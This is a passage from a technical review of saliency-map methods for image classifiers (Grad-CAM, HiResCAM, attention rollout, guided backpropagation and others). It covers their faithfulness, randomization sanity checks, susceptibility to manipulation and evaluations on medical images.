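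### What averaging the gradients does

Step 3 discards information about where in a feature map the activation matters. Suppose a feature map has only two positions, $p$ and $q$, each with an activation of 2. The derivative of $z$ is +1 at $p$ and −0.2 at $q$, so activation at $p$ raises the score and activation at $q$ lowers it. The average derivative is 0.4, and Grad-CAM gives both positions $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$.

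Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed skipping the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

This gives 2 at $p$ and −0.4 at $q$. If the rest of the network is linear, setting the activation at $q$ to 0 would raise the score by 0.4, although Grad-CAM marks $q$ as strongly as $p$. A real layer has hundreds of feature maps, and their errors can cancel out or add up.

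HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to a late layer instead of the pixels. As with any such product, it is exact only if the function is linear from that point on. Draelos and Carin proved that this holds when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. That layer multiplies every activation by its own fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$z = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

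The derivative of $z$ with respect to each activation is its weight, so the inner sum is the HiResCAM value at position $(i,j)$. These values and the constant $b$ add up to $z$. Setting every activation at one position to 0 lowers $z$ by exactly the HiResCAM value there. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights within each map with their average, so its values don't have this property.

Many networks average each feature map over all its positions before the final layer. Every position in a map then has the same weight, so Grad-CAM's averaging changes nothing. At the last convolutional layer of such a network, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map once both are rescaled. Class Activation Mapping (CAM), an earlier method that works only for this kind of network, also produces this map.

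| What follows the last convolutional layer | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over positions, then one fully connected layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact, up to scale | Exact |
| One fully connected layer without averaging | Can mark the wrong positions | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The contribution of each position is exact only in the last layer, before any negative values are removed. In earlier layers, neither method is guaranteed to be exact, even in a ResNet.

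Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet and a DenseNet so that they no longer averaged over positions, then computed maps for 1,449 photographs with outlined objects. For these networks, HiResCAM's maps are the exact contributions by construction, but Grad-CAM's maps differed from them for all 20 object classes. Grad-CAM still overlapped slightly better with the object outlines, scoring 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% for the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% for the DenseNet. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Someone choosing between the methods by localization or plausibility would therefore have picked the less faithful one.

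Draelos and Carin also give two examples from chest CT in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, so a radiologist reading the Grad-CAM maps would have thought the network was using the wrong organ. We can't estimate how often this happens from two chosen examples.

### From grid cells to pixels

Even an exact score for each grid cell can mislead when someone lays the grid over an image. There are three separate reasons.

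First, the cells are large. A 14-by-14 grid over a 224-by-224-pixel image has cells 16 pixels wide, and the map can't separate two things inside the same cell. The problem is worse in radiology, where developers often shrink the scan before the network receives it. If a mammogram was originally 1,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 71 original pixels wide, which may be much wider than a small calcification.

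Second, enlarging the map spreads the colour. With the usual bilinear interpolation, the value of a single bright cell fades to 0 at the centres of the neighbouring cells, so the coloured patch is about 32 pixels wide and covers four times the area of the cell. There is no evidence from the network that the extra pixels matter.

Third, a cell can respond to pixels far outside its own area. The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can affect its activation, and it grows with every convolution and every reduction in grid size. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, it is 196 pixels wide, almost the full width of the image. A lesion could therefore activate a cell over healthy tissue some distance away, and a cell over a lesion could be active because of the lesion's surroundings. HiResCAM has the same problem because it also draws each cell's score at the cell's position.

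### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Any saliency in a part of an image that cannot affect the output is an error. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot use part of its input image. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16 and permanently set to 0 all the weights that connect the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of each final feature map to the first fully connected layer. These 9 rows make up 64% of the grid, but only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) have no influence on the output, because the cells in the remaining five rows have large receptive fields.

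The researchers trained this network on ImageNet. Its most probable label was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network with no weights blocked. It still classified images reasonably well, probably because the objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre.

The test images needed something in the unseen part that a map might highlight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two datasets of 100 images, one image for each of 100 kinds of animal:

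- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another with the same label.
- STACK-GEN consists of images from the generator DALL·E 3 that show one animal stacked on another of the same kind. The researchers cropped them so that one of the animals was mostly in the unseen part.

They measured the error by dividing the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) of the saliency map in the unseen rows by the L2 norm of the whole map. This ratio is not a simple share of the saliency. A uniform map would score 49%, even though only 24% of its saliency lies in the unseen rows.

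| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| GradCAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| ScoreCAM | Score of the image after masking it with the feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | Fall in the score after setting the feature map to 0 | 21.0% | 20.8% |
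| Opti-CAM | Weights that maximize the score of the masked image | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0% | 0% |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the unseen part to some extent. Grad-CAM's error varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX. A map with the average error of 22.7% would have about 5% of its squared saliency in the unseen rows, much less than a uniform map would have, but a faithful map would have none. EigenCAM did slightly worse than a uniform map.

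ScoreCAM and AblationCAM don't use gradients. AblationCAM instead sets its weights by removing each feature map and measuring the change in the score. Both methods still made errors about as large as Grad-CAM's. The fault therefore lies in using one weight for a whole feature map, however that weight is calculated. If the top of a feature map affects the score, the map gets a substantial weight, which the method also applies to the bottom.

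HiResCAM avoids this error because the gradient is exactly 0 wherever the weights are 0. Its proof does not cover this network, which has three fully connected layers, but the proof isn't needed for positions with no influence. However, HiResCAM misses regions that can affect the output. After enlargement, its map is always blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no effect on the output. The remaining 37% can affect it through the receptive fields of cells higher up. Someone checking that strip for a shortcut, such as a printed label, would find nothing even if the network relied on one.

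### The theoretical result

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, then a pooling step, then a single linear layer whose weights for the bottom half of the image are 0. All other weights are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

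$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

$m$ is the patch of the image under that position, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The feature maps are $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it. The bound is the same whether the position is in the half the network uses or the half it ignores. It is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, and it rises as the patch gets brighter.

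The theorem puts a lower limit on the expected saliency in an unused region, meaning its average over random networks. It shows that such saliency is common, but not that every such network highlights the region. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with 0, so the average can't be negative. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer reverses the sign of each position's value before that step. Half of these random networks therefore highlight any given position with a nonzero value, and the other half leave it blank.

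The theorem covers only untrained networks with one linear layer, so the experiment with a trained VGG was needed. Both the theorem and the experiment depend on a network that can treat positions differently after the last convolutional layer. A ResNet that averages over positions can't ignore the bottom rows of its final feature maps, so it doesn't have this failure, but the errors from cell size, enlargement and receptive fields remain.

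### Combining gradients with attention

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps of this kind. A typical one divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch takes in information from all the others, in proportions called attention weights. The network computes its class scores from an additional item, the class token, which collects information in the same way. Each layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights.

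Attention rollout turns the attention weights into a saliency map. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for the information each patch keeps, and divides by 2. It then multiplies all the layers' matrices together. The class token's row in the result gives a score for each patch.

The rollout map is the same for every class because the calculation does not use class scores. A mammogram would get the same map for "benign" and "malignant". Rollout also leaves out the non-linear steps between the attention layers and the final classifier, as *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work showing that quite different attention weights can produce almost the same prediction.

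Gradient Attention Rollout makes the map class-specific by multiplying each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to it. In the notation of *BEE* (2024), the matrix for layer $b$ is

$$A'_b = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(A_b \circ G_b\big)$$

where $A_b$ holds the attention weights, $G_b$ holds their derivatives and $\circ$ multiplies them entry by entry. The rest of the method is the same as in plain rollout. Suppose a head gives patches $p$ and $q$ an attention weight of 0.5 each, with derivatives of +1 and −0.2. The products are 0.5 and −0.1, so the two patches stay distinct, as they do in HiResCAM.

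The similarity ends when the method multiplies layers together. Two negative entries in successive layers produce a positive score, which is one reason some versions keep only the positive products. No proof like the one for HiResCAM shows that the final scores add up to the logit. After a few layers, a patch can also contain information from anywhere in the image.

### Tests on blood cells and breast ultrasound

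Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Gradient Attention Rollout with Grad-CAM on two public datasets. One has 17,092 microscope images of eight types of blood cell, and the other has 780 breast ultrasound images labelled normal, benign or malignant. They fine-tuned four transformers:

- ViT, the standard design.
- DeiT, which learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.
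- DINO, which learned its initial features without labels.
- Swin, which computes attention within small windows.

Accuracy was 97–99% on the blood cells and 79–90% on the ultrasound images.

The maps were tested on 520 blood cell images and 117 ultrasound images. The deletion test masks pixels from most to least salient and records the probability of the class, so a smaller area under the curve indicates a more faithful map. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

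| Images and test | Method | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, deletion (lower is better) | Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| | Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Blood cells, insertion (higher is better) | Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| | Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, deletion (lower is better) | Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
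| | Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, insertion (higher is better) | Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| | Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM scored better in 10 of Barekatain and Glocker's 16 comparisons, tied in one and scored worse in five, which doesn't support their claim that it consistently did better across all four networks. On the deletion test, it scored worse for both ViT and Swin on both datasets. Their narrower conclusion is better supported, since DINO with Grad-CAM had the best score on all four tests. But DINO also had the lowest deletion score on blood cells with Gradient Attention Rollout, so its probabilities may simply fall faster than those of the other networks when pixels are missing.

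Some of the scores are surprisingly bad. If both tests use the same fill, deleting the most salient pixels first produces the same images as inserting the least salient pixels first, so reversing a map's ranking swaps its two scores. For Swin on blood cells, a reversed Grad-CAM map would have scored 0.52 on deletion and 0.82 on insertion, much better than the real map on both. A faithful map should never do worse than its reverse. The two tests may have used different fills, which would make this comparison only approximate.

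The Swin results for Gradient Attention Rollout also need caution, because Swin has no class token and the standard method has to be adapted for it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) leaves Swin out of its rollout tests.

An earlier comparison on photographs ranked the two approaches in the opposite order. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) sorted the pixels of each image into ten groups by saliency and replaced one group at a time with the image's mean value. For each pair of groups, a method gained points if replacing the more salient group caused the larger fall in probability and lost points if it didn't, in both cases in proportion to the difference in saliency. Scores run from −1 to 1, and random maps average 0. Across three transformers on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.114, plain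 attention rollout 0.245 and a gradient-weighted form of rollout 0.456.

The two studies used different images, tests and versions of Grad-CAM. Barekatain and Glocker applied it to the activations of a transformer layer. Wu and colleagues used the version from earlier transformer research, which *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) describes as treating the attention maps of the last layer's heads as the feature maps. The low score for this attention-map version is weak evidence about the version Barekatain and Glocker used.

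Wu and colleagues also measured how much each part of gradient-weighted rollout contributes. The last layer's attention weights alone scored 0.184. From that baseline, combining all the layers raised the score to 0.245, while adding gradients to the last layer alone raised it to 0.378. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights as the map itself.

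## Maps that ignore changes in the model, and maps that can be manipulated

A saliency map that explains a network's output should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways, by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and by training the network on scrambled labels. Some widely used methods produced almost the same map as before. Other researchers have found the opposite fault, in which a change to the image too small to see rearranges the map without changing the prediction.

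### Randomizing the weights

The weight test starts with a trained network and its saliency map for one image:

1. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers.
2. Compute the map for the same image again and measure how similar it is to the original.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well and compare again.
4. Continue until no trained weights remain.

Once all the layers have been randomized, the logits are arbitrary, so a map that still looks the same can't be showing anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and got similar results.

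Their main network was Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, which they randomized in 17 blocks. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). To measure similarity, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and calculated it with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical maps, and compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

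The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomized the model's weights. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers they randomized. This method computes the gradient in the usual way, except that it sets negative values to 0 each time it passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail, also failed the test.

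Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of weights were randomized. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but when signs were included it dropped to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline survives because both methods multiply by the image, so a black background with a value of 0 scores 0 whatever the weights are. Suppose 20% of an image's pixels are white and the rest are black. Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps with a rank correlation of about 0.98 if signs are ignored and about 0 if they are kept. Anyone who looks only at the absolute values would think the maps agreed.

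### Randomizing the labels

Shuffling the training labels breaks the link between images and labels. A network can still memorize the label of every training image, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled versions of the digit and clothing datasets until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those from networks trained on the real labels, using the same test images.

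"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives the example that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, they could not be showing anything about the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly here, but the method still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0 in a network that had learned only random labels. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit stayed clear. An analyst could easily mistake any of these maps for the explanation of a working classifier.

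### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training or neural network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge map of a bird outlines the bird well, so a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will probably accept the map as an explanation.

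They traced part of the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The effect appears even in a single long row of pixels where the brightness jumps from 1 to 5, if the filter has weights of −2, 1 and 0.5 for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour.

The filter gives −0.5 or −2.5 in the flat stretches. The ReLU turns both into 0, so small changes there have no effect and the gradient is 0. The filter gives a positive result only at the two pixels on either side of the jump. The gradient is nonzero only at the four pixels around the jump, with values of −2, −1, 1.5 and 0.5, so the map highlights the edge even though the filter was never trained.

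In this tiny network, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map, because there are no negative derivatives to discard at the ReLU. In deeper networks the maps differ. The plain gradient there depends on positive and negative contributions from all the upper layers, so random weights in those layers scramble it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation seems to partly recover the input image. Under certain conditions, this holds even with random weights.

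Sixt and colleagues (2020) likewise found that guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the weights of later layers. Their analysis, which covers several related methods, uses the fact that repeated multiplication by non-negative weights erases differences in the starting point. Suppose each step back through a network turns a pair of numbers $(a, b)$ into $(2a + b,\ a + 2b)$. Starting from $(1, 0)$ for one class and $(0, 1)$ for another, three steps give $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$. The two maps are almost the same, although they are supposed to explain different classes. Real networks also have negative weights, but guided backpropagation discards negative values at every ReLU, which removes much of the cancellation that could keep the maps distinct.

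### Objections to the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that the results of weight randomization depend on the images used. In many photographs, a single object stands out from a plain background, and a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. Their maps should then look alike even if the method describes each network correctly.

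Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks with two objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. They trained one network to recognize a shape and another to recognize a digit, and compared both with a random network. The maps highlighted the object each network was trained to recognize and looked different from the random network's map. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer either based on such tests.

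This weakens the claim that guided backpropagation is completely independent of the model, but it does not fully answer the criticism of the method. Training on different tasks also changes the early layers, so a method that depended only on those layers could still produce different maps for the two networks.

The result of the weight test also depends on the similarity measure. In the 2018 experiments on Inception v3, Grad-CAM counted as sensitive to the weights, yet its SSIM scores were among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation. A researcher who had used only SSIM might have concluded that both methods failed the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to its own maps and also found them more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, than by rank correlation.

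Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that useless maps can easily have low similarity. A method that returned new random noise every time would get a nearly perfect score, because two sets of noise are uncorrelated. They also found that randomization tests rank methods differently from tests that delete pixels and measure the output.

They also object to the order of randomization. Starting at the top leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged, and a strong activation will probably still have a large effect on the output when the weights above it are random. Suppose the logit is $z = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$, with activations $a_1 = 10$ and $a_2 = 0.1$. If both weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution centred on 0, $a_1$ contributes more to the size of $z$ than $a_2$ does in over 99% of cases. A correct map should therefore keep marking the position of $a_1$,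 but the test would penalize it.

Hedström and colleagues proposed a version of the randomization test that doesn't depend on the order in which layers are randomized or on the choice of similarity measure. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more complex, assuming that random weights should give a less orderly map than trained ones. That assumption can also fail, because random weights can produce a neat outline, as they do in the one-filter network.

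### What passing shows

Passing a randomization test shows that a map depends on the trained weights or the labels, not that it marks the right regions. Reversing the ranking of every map, so that the least important pixels ranked highest, would leave the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization unchanged. Moving every map 50 pixels to the left would change it little. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests, but the experiment with a partly blind VGG showed that it also highlights parts of an image that cannot affect the output.

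In the 2025 paper *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, the low similarity after randomization supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights. The paper takes it to suggest also that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

Failing the randomization test is more informative than passing it, because a method that gives the same map for every set of weights can't help anyone debug a particular network. But if the map merely changes less than expected, the cause may be the images, the similarity measure, or activations that survived the randomization.

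### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays, using the weight test and three other criteria. The X-rays came from two public collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around signs of pneumonia. All eight methods failed at least one criterion.

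The preprint *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) reports the same overall figures and breaks them down by method. The pneumothorax collection had 10,675 images and the pneumonia collection had 14,863. The researchers kept about a tenth of each for testing. The classifiers were Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. Besides the methods already described, the researchers tested XRAI, which uses Integrated Gradients to score whole regions instead of single pixels, and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients.

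In the localization test, each pixel's saliency served as a prediction of whether the pixel lies inside the lesion. At a given saliency cut-off, precision is the share of marked pixels that are inside the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion's pixels that are marked. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes both across all cut-offs, and a perfect map would score 1.

| Map or network | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
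|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the lesion | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average annotation is a single map of where lesions usually are, identical for every patient, yet only XRAI located lesions better. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the disease better with random classifier weights than with trained ones.

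The weight test randomized the weights of Inception v3 from the top layer to the bottom and compared maps using SSIM. A method passed if its maps for the trained and randomized networks were less similar to each other than its maps for different patients were, on average, across 50 random pairs. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia.

The remaining criteria compared maps from separately trained networks. Repeatability is the similarity between maps from two Inception v3 networks, and reproducibility is the similarity between maps from Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. Arun and colleagues set the lower pass mark at an SSIM of 0.5. The table lists the image collections on which each method passed. For localization, the pass mark is the average annotation.

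| Method | Localization | Weight test | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
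| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

A stricter pass mark was the performance of networks trained to locate lesions. Two such networks, trained separately, agreed with an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax and 0.802 on pneumonia. The only result to beat this mark was XRAI's repeatability on pneumonia, at 0.836. SmoothGrad had the worst repeatability on both collections, at 0.176 and 0.270.

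XRAI was the best method on every criterion except the weight test, which it failed on both collections. A hospital that chose its method by localization would have picked one whose maps changed too little when the classifier's weights were randomized.

Guided backpropagation passed the weight test on both collections, and the plain gradient failed it on pneumothorax, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. The images, task and pass threshold were different. Each method had its own threshold, which was lower, and so harder to get under, for methods whose maps already differ a lot between patients. This may have put the plain gradient's speckled maps at a disadvantage. Together, the two studies are better evidence that the result depends on the design of the test than that either method is sound.

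Most of the failures are also weak evidence about faithfulness. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different parts of an X-ray, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues note that nothing requires the explanations to agree, although they consider some robustness desirable. They also point out that a chest tube implies a pneumothorax, yet much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. A map that correctly showed a network relying on the tube would therefore score lower on localization.

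Their practical advice, that anyone who wants to know where a lesion is should train a network to find it, holds whether or not saliency maps are faithful. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) also used four criteria, for X-rays of the arm, and reached the conclusion in its title.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

A small change to an image has different effects on the logit and on the gradient map. If the change is $\delta$, a list with one small number per pixel, then approximately

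$$z(x+\delta) - z(x) \approx \delta^{T}\,\nabla z(x), \qquad \nabla z(x+\delta) - \nabla z(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $\nabla z$ is the gradient and $H$ is the table of its own rates of change, the second derivatives of $z$. The change in the logit depends on the slope, and the change in the map depends on the curvature. Where the function curves sharply, an attacker can look for a $\delta$ that moves the map a long way while the effects on the logit cancel out.

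The gradient of $z = \max(x_1, x_2)$ changes abruptly where the inputs are equal. With $x_1 = 0.50$ and $x_2 = 0.49$, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ to 0.51 increases $z$ by only 0.01 but swaps the two gradient values. Each map still correctly describes how $z$ responds to very small changes to its own input.

Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2017 that such attacks work on real image classifiers, using changes that people can hardly see. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) could make the map resemble a picture of their choice while keeping the network's output almost constant. They attributed the problem to curvature and proposed replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the map. This makes the map harder to manipulate, but the map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

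Some maps change even when the two networks being compared are equivalent. Kindermans and colleagues (2017) considered what happens if the same constant image $m$ is added to every input. A network whose first layer computes $Wx + b$ can compensate by changing its constant term:

$$W(x + m) + (b - Wm) = Wx + b$$

Everything after the first layer stays the same, as do the output and the plain gradient. The gradient-times-input map changes because it now multiplies the gradient by $x + m$. If pixel values originally run from 0 for black to 1 for white and $m$ is −1 everywhere, black pixels become −1 and white pixels become 0, so the white parts of the image, which could have high scores before, now always score 0.

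Integrated Gradients maps change in the same way if the baseline image stays at 0, but not if the baseline shifts along with the images. Developers routinely rescale X-rays, so the maps can change without an attacker.

Someone who controls the training can alter the maps for all images at once. Heo and colleagues (2019) retrained networks with an extra term in the objective that rewarded misleading maps, such as ones that always highlight the edge of the image. Accuracy hardly fell. Adding the same function of the input to every logit has a similar effect in principle, because it changes the gradient map but none of the probabilities. A developer could use such retraining to hide a shortcut from an auditor who checks only the maps. Removing the shortcut from the image and running the network again would be a better check, because it does not depend on the map.

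### Perturbed chest radiographs

*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether saliency maps for medical classifiers ignore changes in the model and whether they can be manipulated. It used 191,229 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, and 7,022 MRI images from a brain tumour dataset. The seven saliency methods tested included the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI.

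Zhang, Chao and colleagues measured whether maps and predictions change together. Their summary of the method, *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), describes two kinds of altered image. One kind changes the prediction to test whether the map changes too, which they call sensitivity. The other changes the map to test robustness. The score is the correlation between the size of the change in the prediction and that in the map, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

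On the chest X-rays, the highest scores of any method were 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0 to 0.25). Changes in the maps were therefore almost independent of changes in the predictions on these images.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its internal design. Their altered images reduced the prototype's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve by 8.6% without affecting the saliency maps. This area is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A radiologist could not have seen from the maps that the predictions had got worse.

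The alterations were also hard to see in the X-rays themselves. Two radiologists tried to identify the altered images in 270 pairs of X-rays and were right less than 44.8% of the time. If they had to choose one image from each pair, guessing would have been right half the time.

The low sensitivity scores are harder to interpret than the low robustness scores. In a linear classifier, $z = w^{T}x$, the gradient map is $w$ for every image. Altering an image can therefore change the prediction while the map stays the same, even though the map shows exactly how the score responds to each pixel. An unchanged map is a fault only if the regions the output depends on have changed, and the correlation score does not measure whether they have.

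The images were also designed to cause problems, so the scores do not measure how often maps and predictions diverge on ordinary scans. They do show that a medical classifier can behave abnormally even when its map is stable and plausible.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) presents robustness as a proxy for clinical relevance in medical imaging. Even if it is useful for that purpose, robustness can't replace a test of faithfulness. The average annotation from the chest X-ray study stays the same when the image or the network changes, so it is perfectly robust but explains nothing about any prediction.

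## Deleting the highlighted regions

Researchers can test a saliency map by removing the parts of the image it ranks highest and measuring how far the network's output falls. The network stays unchanged, so this tests faithfulness more directly than comparing maps with one another. But the result depends on choices such as the order of removal and the size of the patches, and different versions of the test often rank the same saliency methods differently.

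### The deletion curve

The basic test has five steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for one output of the network, such as the probability of cancer.
2. Rank the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from most to least salient.
3. Replace the top-ranked share with a fill, run the network again and record the output.
4. Repeat with larger and larger shares.
5. Plot the output against the share removed and calculate the area under this deletion curve.

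If the map highlights pixels that the output depends on, the output falls quickly and the area is small. The table gives invented results for one image and three removal orders.

| Order of removal | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Least salient first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.7325 |

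Each area is the sum of four strips. A strip is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the outputs at its two ends.

An area of 0.325 has to be compared with the area for random removal, because removing any quarter of an image does some damage. Suppose that random removal on another network gives 0.90, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, an area of 0.275. A map that scored 0.325 on that network would be worse than a random ranking. In the table, the evidence for the map is that its area is 0.225 smaller than the area for random removal.

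*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compared the same three removal orders on real images. On average, the output fell fastest when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and slowest when the lowest-scoring ones were, as in the table.

### Pixel flipping on photographs

The test began with black-and-white images, where removing a pixel meant flipping it to the other value, so researchers often call it pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, removing 100 patches or 15.7% of each image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Their score is the average fall in the output, which they call the area over the perturbation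 curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big) \right\rangle$$

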